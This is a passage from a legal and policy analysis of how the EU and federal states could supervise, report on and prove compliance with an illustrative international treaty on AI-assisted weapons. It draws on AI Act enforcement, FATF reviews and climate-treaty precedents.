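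Until then, each member state can send one representative to accompany the Commission at meetings. The decision also directs the Commission to avoid discussing AI activities that protect national security. This restriction causes little trouble under a convention that excludes such activities, but under a weapons treaty it would leave nobody to answer some of the most important questions.

### Who enforces the AI Act

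The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software that can perform many different tasks. A system is a product built with a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for sorting job applications.

Article 88, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*, gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise providers of general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to assess and reduce their systemic risks.

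The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists offensive cyber capabilities among those risks, along with the ways a model could make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A recital explains a law but does not create duties by itself, so a treaty body should look mainly at Article 55. A voluntary code of practice fills in much of the detail, and most of the relevant companies have signed it.

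The Commission's enforcement powers over these companies began on 2 August 2026. According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission can demand information, test a model, require a company to reduce risks, and have a model restricted or recalled. *Article 101* of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

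This matches the illustrative treaty's duty to supervise much better than any of the three US state laws does, because an official can order a developer to change a model. It is less clear how often the AI Office will do so. The Commission prefers what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and plans to use its formal powers only where dialogue is not enough. Dialogue may well be the quickest way to fix a problem, but because it is confidential, a treaty body will find it hard to tell whether it worked.

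The AI Office is also small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in its evaluation unit just before the powers began. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. The 2026 amendment requires "adequate resources" for the office, but the money is not guaranteed because it is subject to the normal budget process.

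National market surveillance authorities remain responsible for most AI systems. They can inspect documents, data sets and source code, require corrections and impose penalties. The highest fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to DATUREX's *Art. 99 AI Act*. For most other violations, it is €15 million or 3 percent. Member states write the detailed rules on penalties, and in some, a court has to impose the fine.

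The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, rewrote Article 75 of the AI Act to move some of this work to the AI Office. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model made by the same developer or another company in its group. It also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

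The following table shows how the division works.

| Example | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A frontier model on the EU market | AI Office |
| A chatbot made by the company that trained its model | AI Office |
| An AI search tool inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A German company's laboratory assistant, built on another company's model | German authority for the assistant, AI Office for the model |
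| A safety system for an electricity grid, even if the model's developer built it | National authority |
| A system used only for military or national security purposes | Nobody under the AI Act |

The exception for electricity grids matters for the illustrative treaty because a grid is an obvious target for a major cyberattack. The AI Office might supervise the model that an attacker misused, while a national authority supervised the AI meant to keep the grid running. A report on the attack would need information from both.

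The AI Office also depends on national authorities when it investigates a system. If it wanted to inspect the Paris office of a chatbot developer, the inspection would go roughly like this:

1. The AI Office tells the French authority in advance.
2. If French law requires a judge's permission, the AI Office applies for it. The judge can reject a search that is arbitrary or excessive, but cannot decide whether the investigation is necessary.
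3. The inspectors enter the premises, copy records and question staff. They can also seal rooms.
4. If the company obstructs them, the French authority must help and, where appropriate, ask the police to assist.

The AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate. It must publish its decisions on violations, which would give a treaty body a reliable public record. Some of the procedure is still unsettled, and the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) responds to a draft of the more detailed rules.

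A national authority that suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to investigate, and the office then has up to four months to announce whether it will act. Four months is reasonable for a mislabelled chatbot but far too slow if someone is using the chatbot to plan an attack. In an emergency, the treaty body would depend on both authorities acting faster than the timetable requires.

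### How many members have named their authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as the single point of contact for the Commission and other countries. In March 2026, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points.

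The total was still eight in mid-April. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, but the entries for the last three still awaited final national decisions.

The most recent full count, from 17 June 2026, is by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that tracks the Act. Nine member states had named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test AI products. Another 12 had made partial progress, such as a pending bill or one appointment, and six had named no authority. The situation has probably improved since then. *Single Point of Contact*, from Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes a single German contact point, although Germany's entry on the Commission's list was blank in April.

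The law firm CMS gives a very different figure in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, which reports that every member state complied and that the Commission published a list of about 2,000 authorities. That total probably includes many regulators that already enforce other product and financial rules. It gives little indication of how many of the authorities have staff who can examine an AI system.

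A country can also name too many authorities for an outsider to follow easily. Ireland had designated about 15 by September 2025, according to Euronews (2025). That may be sensible, since a bank regulator understands banks better than a general AI office would, but a treaty body would rely on the Irish contact point to collect all the authorities' answers.

These delays have already weakened the EU's evidence. The Digital Omnibus cites the late creation of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The delays do less harm for frontier models, because the AI Office can supervise a developer even if Hungary, for example, has not named an authority. But the Office might then have no national authority to ask for help with an inspection in Budapest.

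The Commission can respond to a missing authority with infringement proceedings, its legal action against members that break EU law. It announces new cases in regular batches, the latest of which is covered in EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). It is unclear whether any of these cases concern authorities under the AI Act. If none do, that would be a bad sign more than a year after the deadline.

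### When a region fails to carry out EU law

A member that is a federation may leave some of this work to its regions, but it remains responsible for the result. The Court of Justice applied this rule to Belgium in the 1980s. Belgium had failed to carry out several waste directives, which are EU laws that members must put into effect through their own legislation. The court issued rulings against Belgium in 1982, and the Commission sued again when Belgium had not complied with four of them.

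Belgium's government replied that its constitutional reforms had given the subject to the regions, and that it could neither force them to legislate nor pass the rules for them. In 1988 the court accepted that a member state may let its regions carry out a directive, but held that the state must still make sure they do so and cannot excuse a failure by pointing to its own constitution.

The International Court of Justice later applied the same principle to the United States over Texas, but the EU has a stronger way to enforce it because its Court of Justice can now fine members that ignore its judgments. In 2013 it ordered Belgium to pay €10 million, plus €859,404 for every further six months of delay, for failing to comply with a 2004 ruling on sewage treatment, a regional responsibility.

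Both federations have adapted to this pressure. Since 1993, Belgium's constitution has let the federal authorities temporarily act in place of a region after an international or supranational court rules against Belgium because of that region. A 2006 amendment to Germany's constitution makes the Länder pay their share when the country owes money for breaking EU law. The United States has no comparable arrangement for making a state comply with a treaty.

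The Commission can use the same procedure against a member that breaks a treaty the EU has joined. In 2004 the Court of Justice ruled against France because a power station was discharging fresh water and silt into the Étang de Berre, a saltwater lagoon near Marseille. France had breached a mixed agreement on pollution in the Mediterranean. The court held that the Commission could enforce France's duties under it because the agreement largely covered a subject on which the EU had legislated.

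For the illustrative treaty, this would make the EU's promises about AI supervision more credible than those of most federations. The main weakness is that compliance can be slow. Belgium took years to comply with the rulings on waste and sewage, which would be too long for a treaty on AI-assisted weapons. The AI Act avoids part of this problem because it is a regulation, so its rules bind companies without further legislation by a member state or a region such as a German Land.

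### Why a weapons treaty might need both

The EU seems more willing than the United States to discuss an international agreement. Uuk cites a POLITICO report that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security. The EU also supports an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety.

If that led to the illustrative treaty, the EU could not keep all of its promises alone. The AI Act's list of banned practices includes social scoring and, since December 2026, AI apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, but not helping someone build a weapon. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* found that the Act covers malicious uses of AI unevenly.

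The duty to prohibit requires criminal law, which mostly belongs to member states. The EU can set minimum rules for some serious crimes, and it has directives on terrorism and on attacks against computer systems. The terrorism directive covers developing chemical and biological weapons, but only when done with a terrorist aim. Neither directive applies to Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU criminal law. Member states must still pass the statutes, and their police and prosecutors handle the cases. The EU's own prosecutor's office deals with crimes against the EU's budget.

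For chemical weapons, the member states can already offer better evidence. All 27 belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, though the EU itself does not. France could cite its laws implementing the convention, just as the United States could cite its 1998 Act.

National security is another obstacle to the EU joining a treaty without its member states. The EU's founding treaties leave national security solely to each member state, and the AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a French intelligence agency developed a model for attacking foreign power grids, the AI Office would have no authority over it. A treaty that left out such models would miss some of the AI most likely to be used in a major cyberattack.

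Having the member states join without the EU would not work well either. France could promise to make weapons assistance a crime, but it could not promise that a French official would order a frontier developer to reduce a model's risks, because Article 88 gives that power exclusively to the Commission. The AI Office could still order this, but it is part of the EU, which would have no obligations to the treaty body.

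The Arms Trade Treaty is a precedent for joining this way. Only countries can be parties to it, but parts of it concern trade, where the EU has exclusive authority. In 2014 the Council of the European Union authorised member states to ratify it in the EU's interest, and all of them have joined. This made sense because national governments issue most export licences anyway. It would suit the illustrative treaty less well, since the AI Office would be the main supervisor.

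A mixed agreement therefore seems the best option. The decision on the AI Convention allows for one, because it requires the EU to assess the division of powers separately for each future treaty. The EU and its members already report to the IAEA on a subject they share, under Euratom's safeguards agreement with the agency.

The drawback is delay, since each member has to ratify under its own constitution. In October 2016, Belgium could not sign the EU's trade agreement with Canada until Wallonia, a region of about 3.6 million people, dropped its objections. This delayed the agreement for a bloc of roughly 500 million. A treaty on AI weapons would probably be less controversial than one on trade, but a single reluctant parliament could still hold it up.

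Some members might also join years after the EU. The EU joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1998, while Denmark joined in 2004. If that happened with the illustrative treaty, the AI Office could supervise frontier models throughout the EU from the start, but the late member would have no treaty obligation to enact a criminal ban until it joined. The EU could avoid this by waiting to ratify until every member was ready, but the slowest member would then determine when the EU joined. It would be better to let the EU join early and require it to list the members that had not joined.

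### What a declaration of competence would have to contain

A mixed agreement has to show outsiders who is responsible for what, usually through a declaration of competence in which the EU describes the subjects its member states have transferred to it. The Convention on the Law of the Sea and the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities both require one.

These declarations can be vague. For the disability convention, the EU attached a list of its laws and noted that its powers were continuously developing. A reader could learn from that list which laws exist, but not who is responsible for a particular failure. To be useful under the illustrative treaty, a declaration would have to be organized by the treaty's duties rather than by EU laws.

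| Duty | What the EU would answer for | What each member would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Minimum rules in its criminal law directives | Criminal statutes, investigations and prosecutions |
| Supervise | General-purpose models, and the systems that Article 75 gives to the AI Office | Other AI systems, plus military and national security AI |
| Report | The AI Office's decisions, fines and incident information | Prosecutions, the work of national authorities, and incidents outside the AI Act |

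The table does not resolve some difficult cases, such as when a company sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry. The AI Office would supervise the public version, and the ministry's government would have to answer for the military version. The declaration should name an office in each member state that can explain what happens to a model after it enters military use, even if that office cannot disclose the details.

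It should also specify which information the EU may share. Under new Article 75a(8), information that the AI Office collects with its powers over AI systems may be used only for the AI Act's purposes, which do not obviously include reporting under a weapons treaty. Article 78 permits exchanges of confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, but a treaty body may not count as such a regulator. The EU might therefore need to amend the Act before it could send a detailed incident report, much as California would have to amend SB 53 before reporting confidential incidents abroad.

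National authorities already send the Commission some of the evidence that a treaty body would want. They report on their market surveillance every year, and *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces a rule that member states must also report their fines and any related court cases. The EU could pass on summaries of these reports with little extra work. The summaries would not cover prosecutions for weapons offences, which each member state would have to report separately.

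The Convention on the Law of the Sea also has a good rule for disputes about responsibility. Any party can ask the EU and its members which of them is responsible for a specific matter. If they don't answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they become jointly and severally liable, so the other party can hold any one of them responsible for the whole breach.

A country harmed by an AI-assisted attack can't control the EU's internal arrangements, so it makes sense for the EU and its members to bear the risk of confusion between them. This could seem unfair to a small member like Latvia, which has little influence over how the AI Office inspects an American developer and might not want to answer for the Office's mistakes. But Latvia and the other members can avoid joint liability by giving a clear and timely answer with the EU.

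Finally, the EU would have to keep the declaration up to date. A declaration filed in June 2026 would have been wrong by the end of the summer, because the Digital Omnibus moved supervision of many systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The treaty should require the EU to report such a change before it takes effect and to say who will finish any open investigations.

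## How a federation could assemble its proof

A declaration like the EU's would set out for a treaty body who is responsible for what. A federation that joined the illustrative treaty would also have to show that its states or provinces had carried out their responsibilities. No international body has yet judged a federation on its AI laws, but several have judged federations on subjects that states or provinces control. The most instructive case concerns company ownership in the United States, because reviewers graded the country badly, then well, then badly again within about ten years.

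### Who owns American companies

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Its 40 Recommendations are not a treaty, but governments care about its reviews because a bad one can make foreign banks wary of customers from that country. Reviewers separately grade a country's technical compliance, meaning the laws and rules it has, and its effectiveness, meaning what those laws achieve.

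Recommendation 24 asks countries to ensure that investigators can quickly find out who really owns or controls a company. This person, called the beneficial owner, may be hiding behind other companies or a hired director. In the United States, people form companies under state law, and the 56 states and territories, counting the District of Columbia, each have their own rules.

FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures in the United States* (2016) gave the country the lowest possible grade on beneficial ownership for both its laws and its results. No law required anyone to record beneficial owners systematically, so investigators often had to use slow and expensive surveillance. The law firm Davis Polk noted in its summary that states generally did not verify the company information they collected.

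The reviewers told the United States to require that somebody obtain the information "at the Federal level", rather than asking 56 jurisdictions to change their company laws. They also asked for better statistics from the states. Federal prosecutors were winning over 1,200 money laundering convictions a year, but the reviewers found little data on state prosecutions, and what they did receive suggested that money laundering was not a priority for the states.

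Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The original reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), required tens of millions of companies to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2024, FATF announced in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) that it had upgraded the United States on Recommendation 24 from "non-compliant" to "largely compliant", the second-highest of four grades.

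FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) explains the upgrade. Five states did not reliably provide lists of company directors or officers, but the reviewers gave this gap little weight because only one of the five was among the ten most popular places to form a company. This is a useful precedent for judging a federation by how much activity a gap affects, as well as by how many units have it.

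But the upgrade covered only the law. The reviewers said they had not assessed whether results had improved, and they could hardly have done so because the reporting rule was less than three months old.

A year later, FinCEN removed the reporting requirement for US companies and US persons. GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *Corporate Transparency* (2026) that the change exempted about 99 percent of the entities that previously had to report, and urged the Treasury to address the resulting gaps in ownership information. FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

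Congress had not amended the Corporate Transparency Act, so anyone who checked only the statute would have seen no change. For about a year and a half, FATF's official grade was still based on a system that no longer existed, because FATF did not change the grade until its next full evaluation, which it adopted in October 2026 and published on 1 December.

*FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026) quotes the new findings, which lower the rating for Recommendation 24 to "partially compliant" and rate effectiveness "Low", as in 2016. The narrower rule covers an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year, whereas the original was meant to cover 32 million companies. State registries "generally do not collect" beneficial ownership information, so the country had little else to rely on.

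The evaluation was mostly favorable. The reviewers graded nine of 11 outcomes as high or substantial and accepted that US authorities can identify owners in complex investigations. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reports that FATF considers the financial system otherwise mature and highly capable. The United States now has three years to carry out a list of improvements.

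FATF was probably right in 2016 that one federal rule would be easier to run and check than 56 local ones. But with one federal rule, a single agency could remove almost all of the evidence without a vote in Congress. If even a few large states had collected owners' names, the United States would still have had some evidence to show. This strengthens the case for a federal floor on AI regulation rather than a ceiling.

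The records may also disappear. FinCEN had received about 15 million reports from domestic companies and plans to delete information about US persons, citing privacy and security. Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting* reports that nearly two dozen states have sued over the rule, arguing that the administration illegally repealed a law Congress enacted. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, the states also want the court to stop the deletion while the case continues. If they win after FinCEN has deleted the data, companies might have to report again, but the information investigators once had would be hard to reconstruct.

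### State law before the Human Rights Committee

FATF sent its own reviewers to the United States, while the Human Rights Committee depends more on what the federal government tells it about the states.

The US government does tell the committee a fair amount about its states. In 2010 the State Department's legal adviser wrote to every governor about the human rights treaties the United States had joined and the reports it owed under them. The report that followed in 2011 described state laws as well as federal ones, including states' moves to abolish the death penalty. When the committee questioned the United States in Geneva in 2014, the delegation included the attorney general of Mississippi and the mayor of Salt Lake City.

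The committee then criticised the United States for several things that states control, such as "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat. It also asked for stronger monitoring of human rights at the federal, state, local and tribal levels.

For an AI treaty, the best part of this practice is bringing state officials to the meeting. A California official who reads incident reports could answer questions a diplomat couldn't. The written reports are a weaker model because they mostly give examples. If the State Department describes good laws in four states, the reader can't tell whether the other 46 have similar laws, worse ones or none.

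### States that stayed with the Paris Agreement

On 1 June 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The governors of California, New York and Washington responded the same day by forming the US Climate Alliance, whose members promised to keep pursuing the agreement's goals. The alliance grew to about two dozen states and territories, with more than half of the US population.

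The United States remained a party until its withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and until then the emissions cuts made by Alliance states were American cuts, regardless of the President's position. The country rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Since then, the states have had no national commitment under the agreement to help fulfil, and they cannot join it themselves.

Reporting proved even harder for states to take over. In April 2025, the federal government missed the deadline for sending the UN its annual inventory of greenhouse gas emissions, which it had submitted for decades. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a public records request and published it. But neither the group nor the Alliance could submit it on behalf of the United States.

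If the United States joined the illustrative treaty and later lost interest, California could probably keep supervising its developers, but it could not make the federal government file a report. A treaty body should therefore be able to accept information directly from a constituent unit, and label it as coming from that unit, when the national government stops reporting.

### Articles 24 and 26 of the AI Convention

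The AI Convention will be the first treaty to require its parties to report specifically on AI. Under Article 24, each party must report within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. The report must describe what the party has done to apply the convention to public authorities and to address the risks from private companies. Since the convention cannot take effect before April 2027, the first deadline would be April 2029 at the earliest.

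Article 26 requires each party to have at least one effective mechanism for overseeing compliance. The bodies responsible must act independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. A party with several such bodies must help them cooperate where practicable. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that a party may use existing bodies, including an office inside a government department if it is separate enough from the officials it oversees.

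Neither article mentions constituent units. Article 24 doesn't specify whether Canada, for example, would have to describe each province's laws or could send a few paragraphs about provinces in general. If Canada made the federal reservation, it might report only on the central government and its letters to the provinces.

Article 26 does not prevent a provincial agency from serving as an oversight mechanism. But an Ontario agency could oversee compliance only in Ontario, so Canada would need other bodies for the rest of the country. The explanatory report discusses cooperation between bodies in different sectors, such as data protection and equality, but not between levels of government.

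The Conference of the Parties could settle much of this when it designs the report form. But the format depends on the Conference's rules of procedure, which need consensus, so a federation that didn't want to report on each unit could hold out for a vaguer form. Under a weapons treaty, it would be safer to put the requirement to report on each unit in the treaty itself.

### What the file would contain

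A federation that joined the illustrative treaty could send a file with seven parts. Most have some precedent, but a few go well beyond it, and no existing treaty body seems to require all seven.

| Part of the file | What the federation would send | Precedent or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory by unit | Each unit's laws on each duty, with "none" where there is no law | The Refugee Convention's statement of law and practice is a precedent. Listing every gap without a request is an inference. |
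| Match of laws to duties | The section that meets each duty and the developers it binds | The Resolution 1540 matrix and FATF's point-by-point reviews are precedents. Naming the developers is an inference. |
| Enforcement records | Staff, budgets, inspections, orders, penalties and court cases in each unit | FATF's effectiveness grades and its request for state statistics are precedents. |
| Agreements between levels | Signed terms for sharing and keeping records | Germany's Lindau Agreement shows that federations can make such deals. Filing them with a treaty body is an inference. |
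| Central contact | One national office that can collect answers from every unit | The Chemical Weapons Convention's national authority is a precedent. |
| Notice of changes | New laws, repeals, exemptions, court orders and agreed pauses in enforcement | The Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the EU report shifts in its powers. Including court orders and pauses is an inference. |
| Federal power to fill gaps | The legal power, who can use it and how quickly | Belgium's constitution contains one. Requiring it, or an explanation for its absence, is an inference. |

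The inventory is the easiest part. For the United States, most entries would be "none", because only three states have frontier AI laws. Writing "none" instead of leaving these entries blank avoids the ambiguity of the blanks in the Resolution 1540 matrix.

Matching laws to treaty duties takes more care, because a law like SB 53 can mention biological weapons without banning help with them. The central government should sign this part of the file because it will have to answer for any mistakes.

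The enforcement records would be the hardest to collect and the most informative. States will not want to send confidential incident reports abroad, but they don't need to. If California and New York used the same reference number for each incident, a federal office could remove duplicates and send the treaty body an accurate national count without naming any company. The treaty body should still be able to check a sample. FATF's reviewers spent nearly three weeks in the United States in March 2026, and a similar visit could include the state offices that receive incident reports.

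A legislature usually cannot stop its successors from repealing a law, so California's governor could not credibly promise that SB 53 would last ten years. But in an agreement with the federal government, the state could promise to give early notice of a proposed repeal, share certain reports and keep its records for a fixed period. FinCEN's plan to delete ownership data suggests that the federal government should also promise to keep its own records for a fixed period.

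A federation's central contact needs enough authority that state agencies can't ignore its letters. Otherwise, the treaty body gets little more than an address to write to. Naming a contact is the easier step, and EU members were slow to do it under the AI Act.

Notice of changes has to cover more than repeals. An agency rule removed most of the Corporate Transparency Act's effect, and Colorado agreed to pause enforcement of its AI law. A reasonable rule would require notice before a planned change takes effect, and within a few days of a court order or an agreed pause.

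The most valuable part of the file would be evidence of a federal power to fill gaps that states leave. Bills pending in Congress could create one, but a power that depends on passing a new law after something goes wrong is too slow. The United States already has a better model in workplace safety. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets states run their own programmes if they are at least as effective as the federal one. California and more than 20 other states do this. OSHA covers private employers in the rest, and can take over again if a state gives up its programme.

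An AI supervisor could work the same way. States that wanted to supervise developers would do so, and a federal office would supervise developers in the other states. Congress would not order any state to act, so the arrangement should comply with the rule against commandeering. This arrangement would not work in a federation whose central government lacks the power to regulate AI developers. That government would have to say so in its file and rely more on agreements with its units.

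### Ten developers in three units

Suppose a federation has ten frontier developers in three constituent units. Each unit's law applies only to developers based in that unit, and the federation has no relevant national law.

| Unit | Developers | Share of training compute | What its law covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 80% | Supervision and reporting |
| B | 2 | 15% | Reporting only |
| C | 1 | 5% | Nothing |

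Training compute is the computing power developers use to train their models. The coverage for a duty is the sum of the shares of the units whose laws meet it. For reporting, that is A's 80 percent plus B's 15 percent, or 95 percent.

| Duty | Developers covered | Compute covered | Compute covered if a court suspends A's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Supervise | 7 of 10 | 80% | 0% |
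| Report | 9 of 10 | 95% | 15% |

The zero for the duty to prohibit is easy to overlook in a file with so many AI statutes. No legislature in this federation has made it a crime to help build a weapon with AI, and better supervision in unit A would not change that.

The last column shows how much coverage depends on one law. If a court suspended A's statute, the federation would have no supervised developers the next day, even though its legislatures had changed nothing. The 80 percent figure alone doesn't show this, so the federation should also report what coverage would be without its most important law.

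Annual averages can also hide a gap in supervision. If the suspension lasted three months, nobody would supervise any developer during that time, but average coverage for the year would still be 60 percent for supervision and 75 percent for reporting. The averages would be the same if A's law stayed in force all year but a developer with 20 percent of the compute moved from A to C at the start of the year. In that case, six developers would have a supervisor all year. A treaty body would need dates and developers' names to tell the two cases apart.

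The percentages are also least reliable where reporting is missing. The developer in C reports to nobody, so its 5 percent share is an estimate. If it used twice as much compute as estimated, reporting coverage would be about 90 percent instead of 95. Only an office with the power to demand figures from all ten companies could give a firm number.

### Why 95 percent may not be enough

The illustrative treaty requires the party to report its serious incidents, and it makes no exception for the 5 percent of compute that reporting does not cover. If C's developer has a serious incident and tells nobody, the national report will be wrong. The duty to supervise is equally strict, since it covers every developer of the most capable models. In *Toonen*, Australia was found in breach even though five of its states had better laws.

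FATF could give little weight to a gap in five states because its grades allow for minor shortcomings. Allowing for them makes sense with money laundering, where a country with fewer anonymous companies probably has a smaller problem, but not with weapons, where one model could be enough to help someone carry out an attack. C's developer might have the weakest safeguards in the country even if it uses little compute.

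A treaty body can fairly tolerate some missed violations, since no government catches every one, while insisting that every developer be subject to some authority. When an inspector in a centralised country is careless, someone has the authority to step in, but nobody has that authority in unit C.

It also doesn't have to treat every breach alike. It could record that the federation had breached its duties to supervise and report, and use the coverage figures to decide how urgent the problem was. It might give the federation a year to deal with B and C while A's law was in force, but it should ask for a plan within days if a court suspended that law.

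Negotiators could also write a threshold into the treaty, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for some industrial chemicals. A plant that makes no more than 30 tonnes a year of a Schedule 3 chemical generally does not have to declare it. A similar threshold might work for supervising AI developers, if governments could agree on how to measure danger, but not for the criminal ban, which has no minimum quantity in the chemical treaty either.

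The federation could avoid most of this argument by passing a national law to supervise any developer that no unit supervises. That law would normally cover three companies, two in B and one in C, and would extend to all ten on the day a court suspended A's law.
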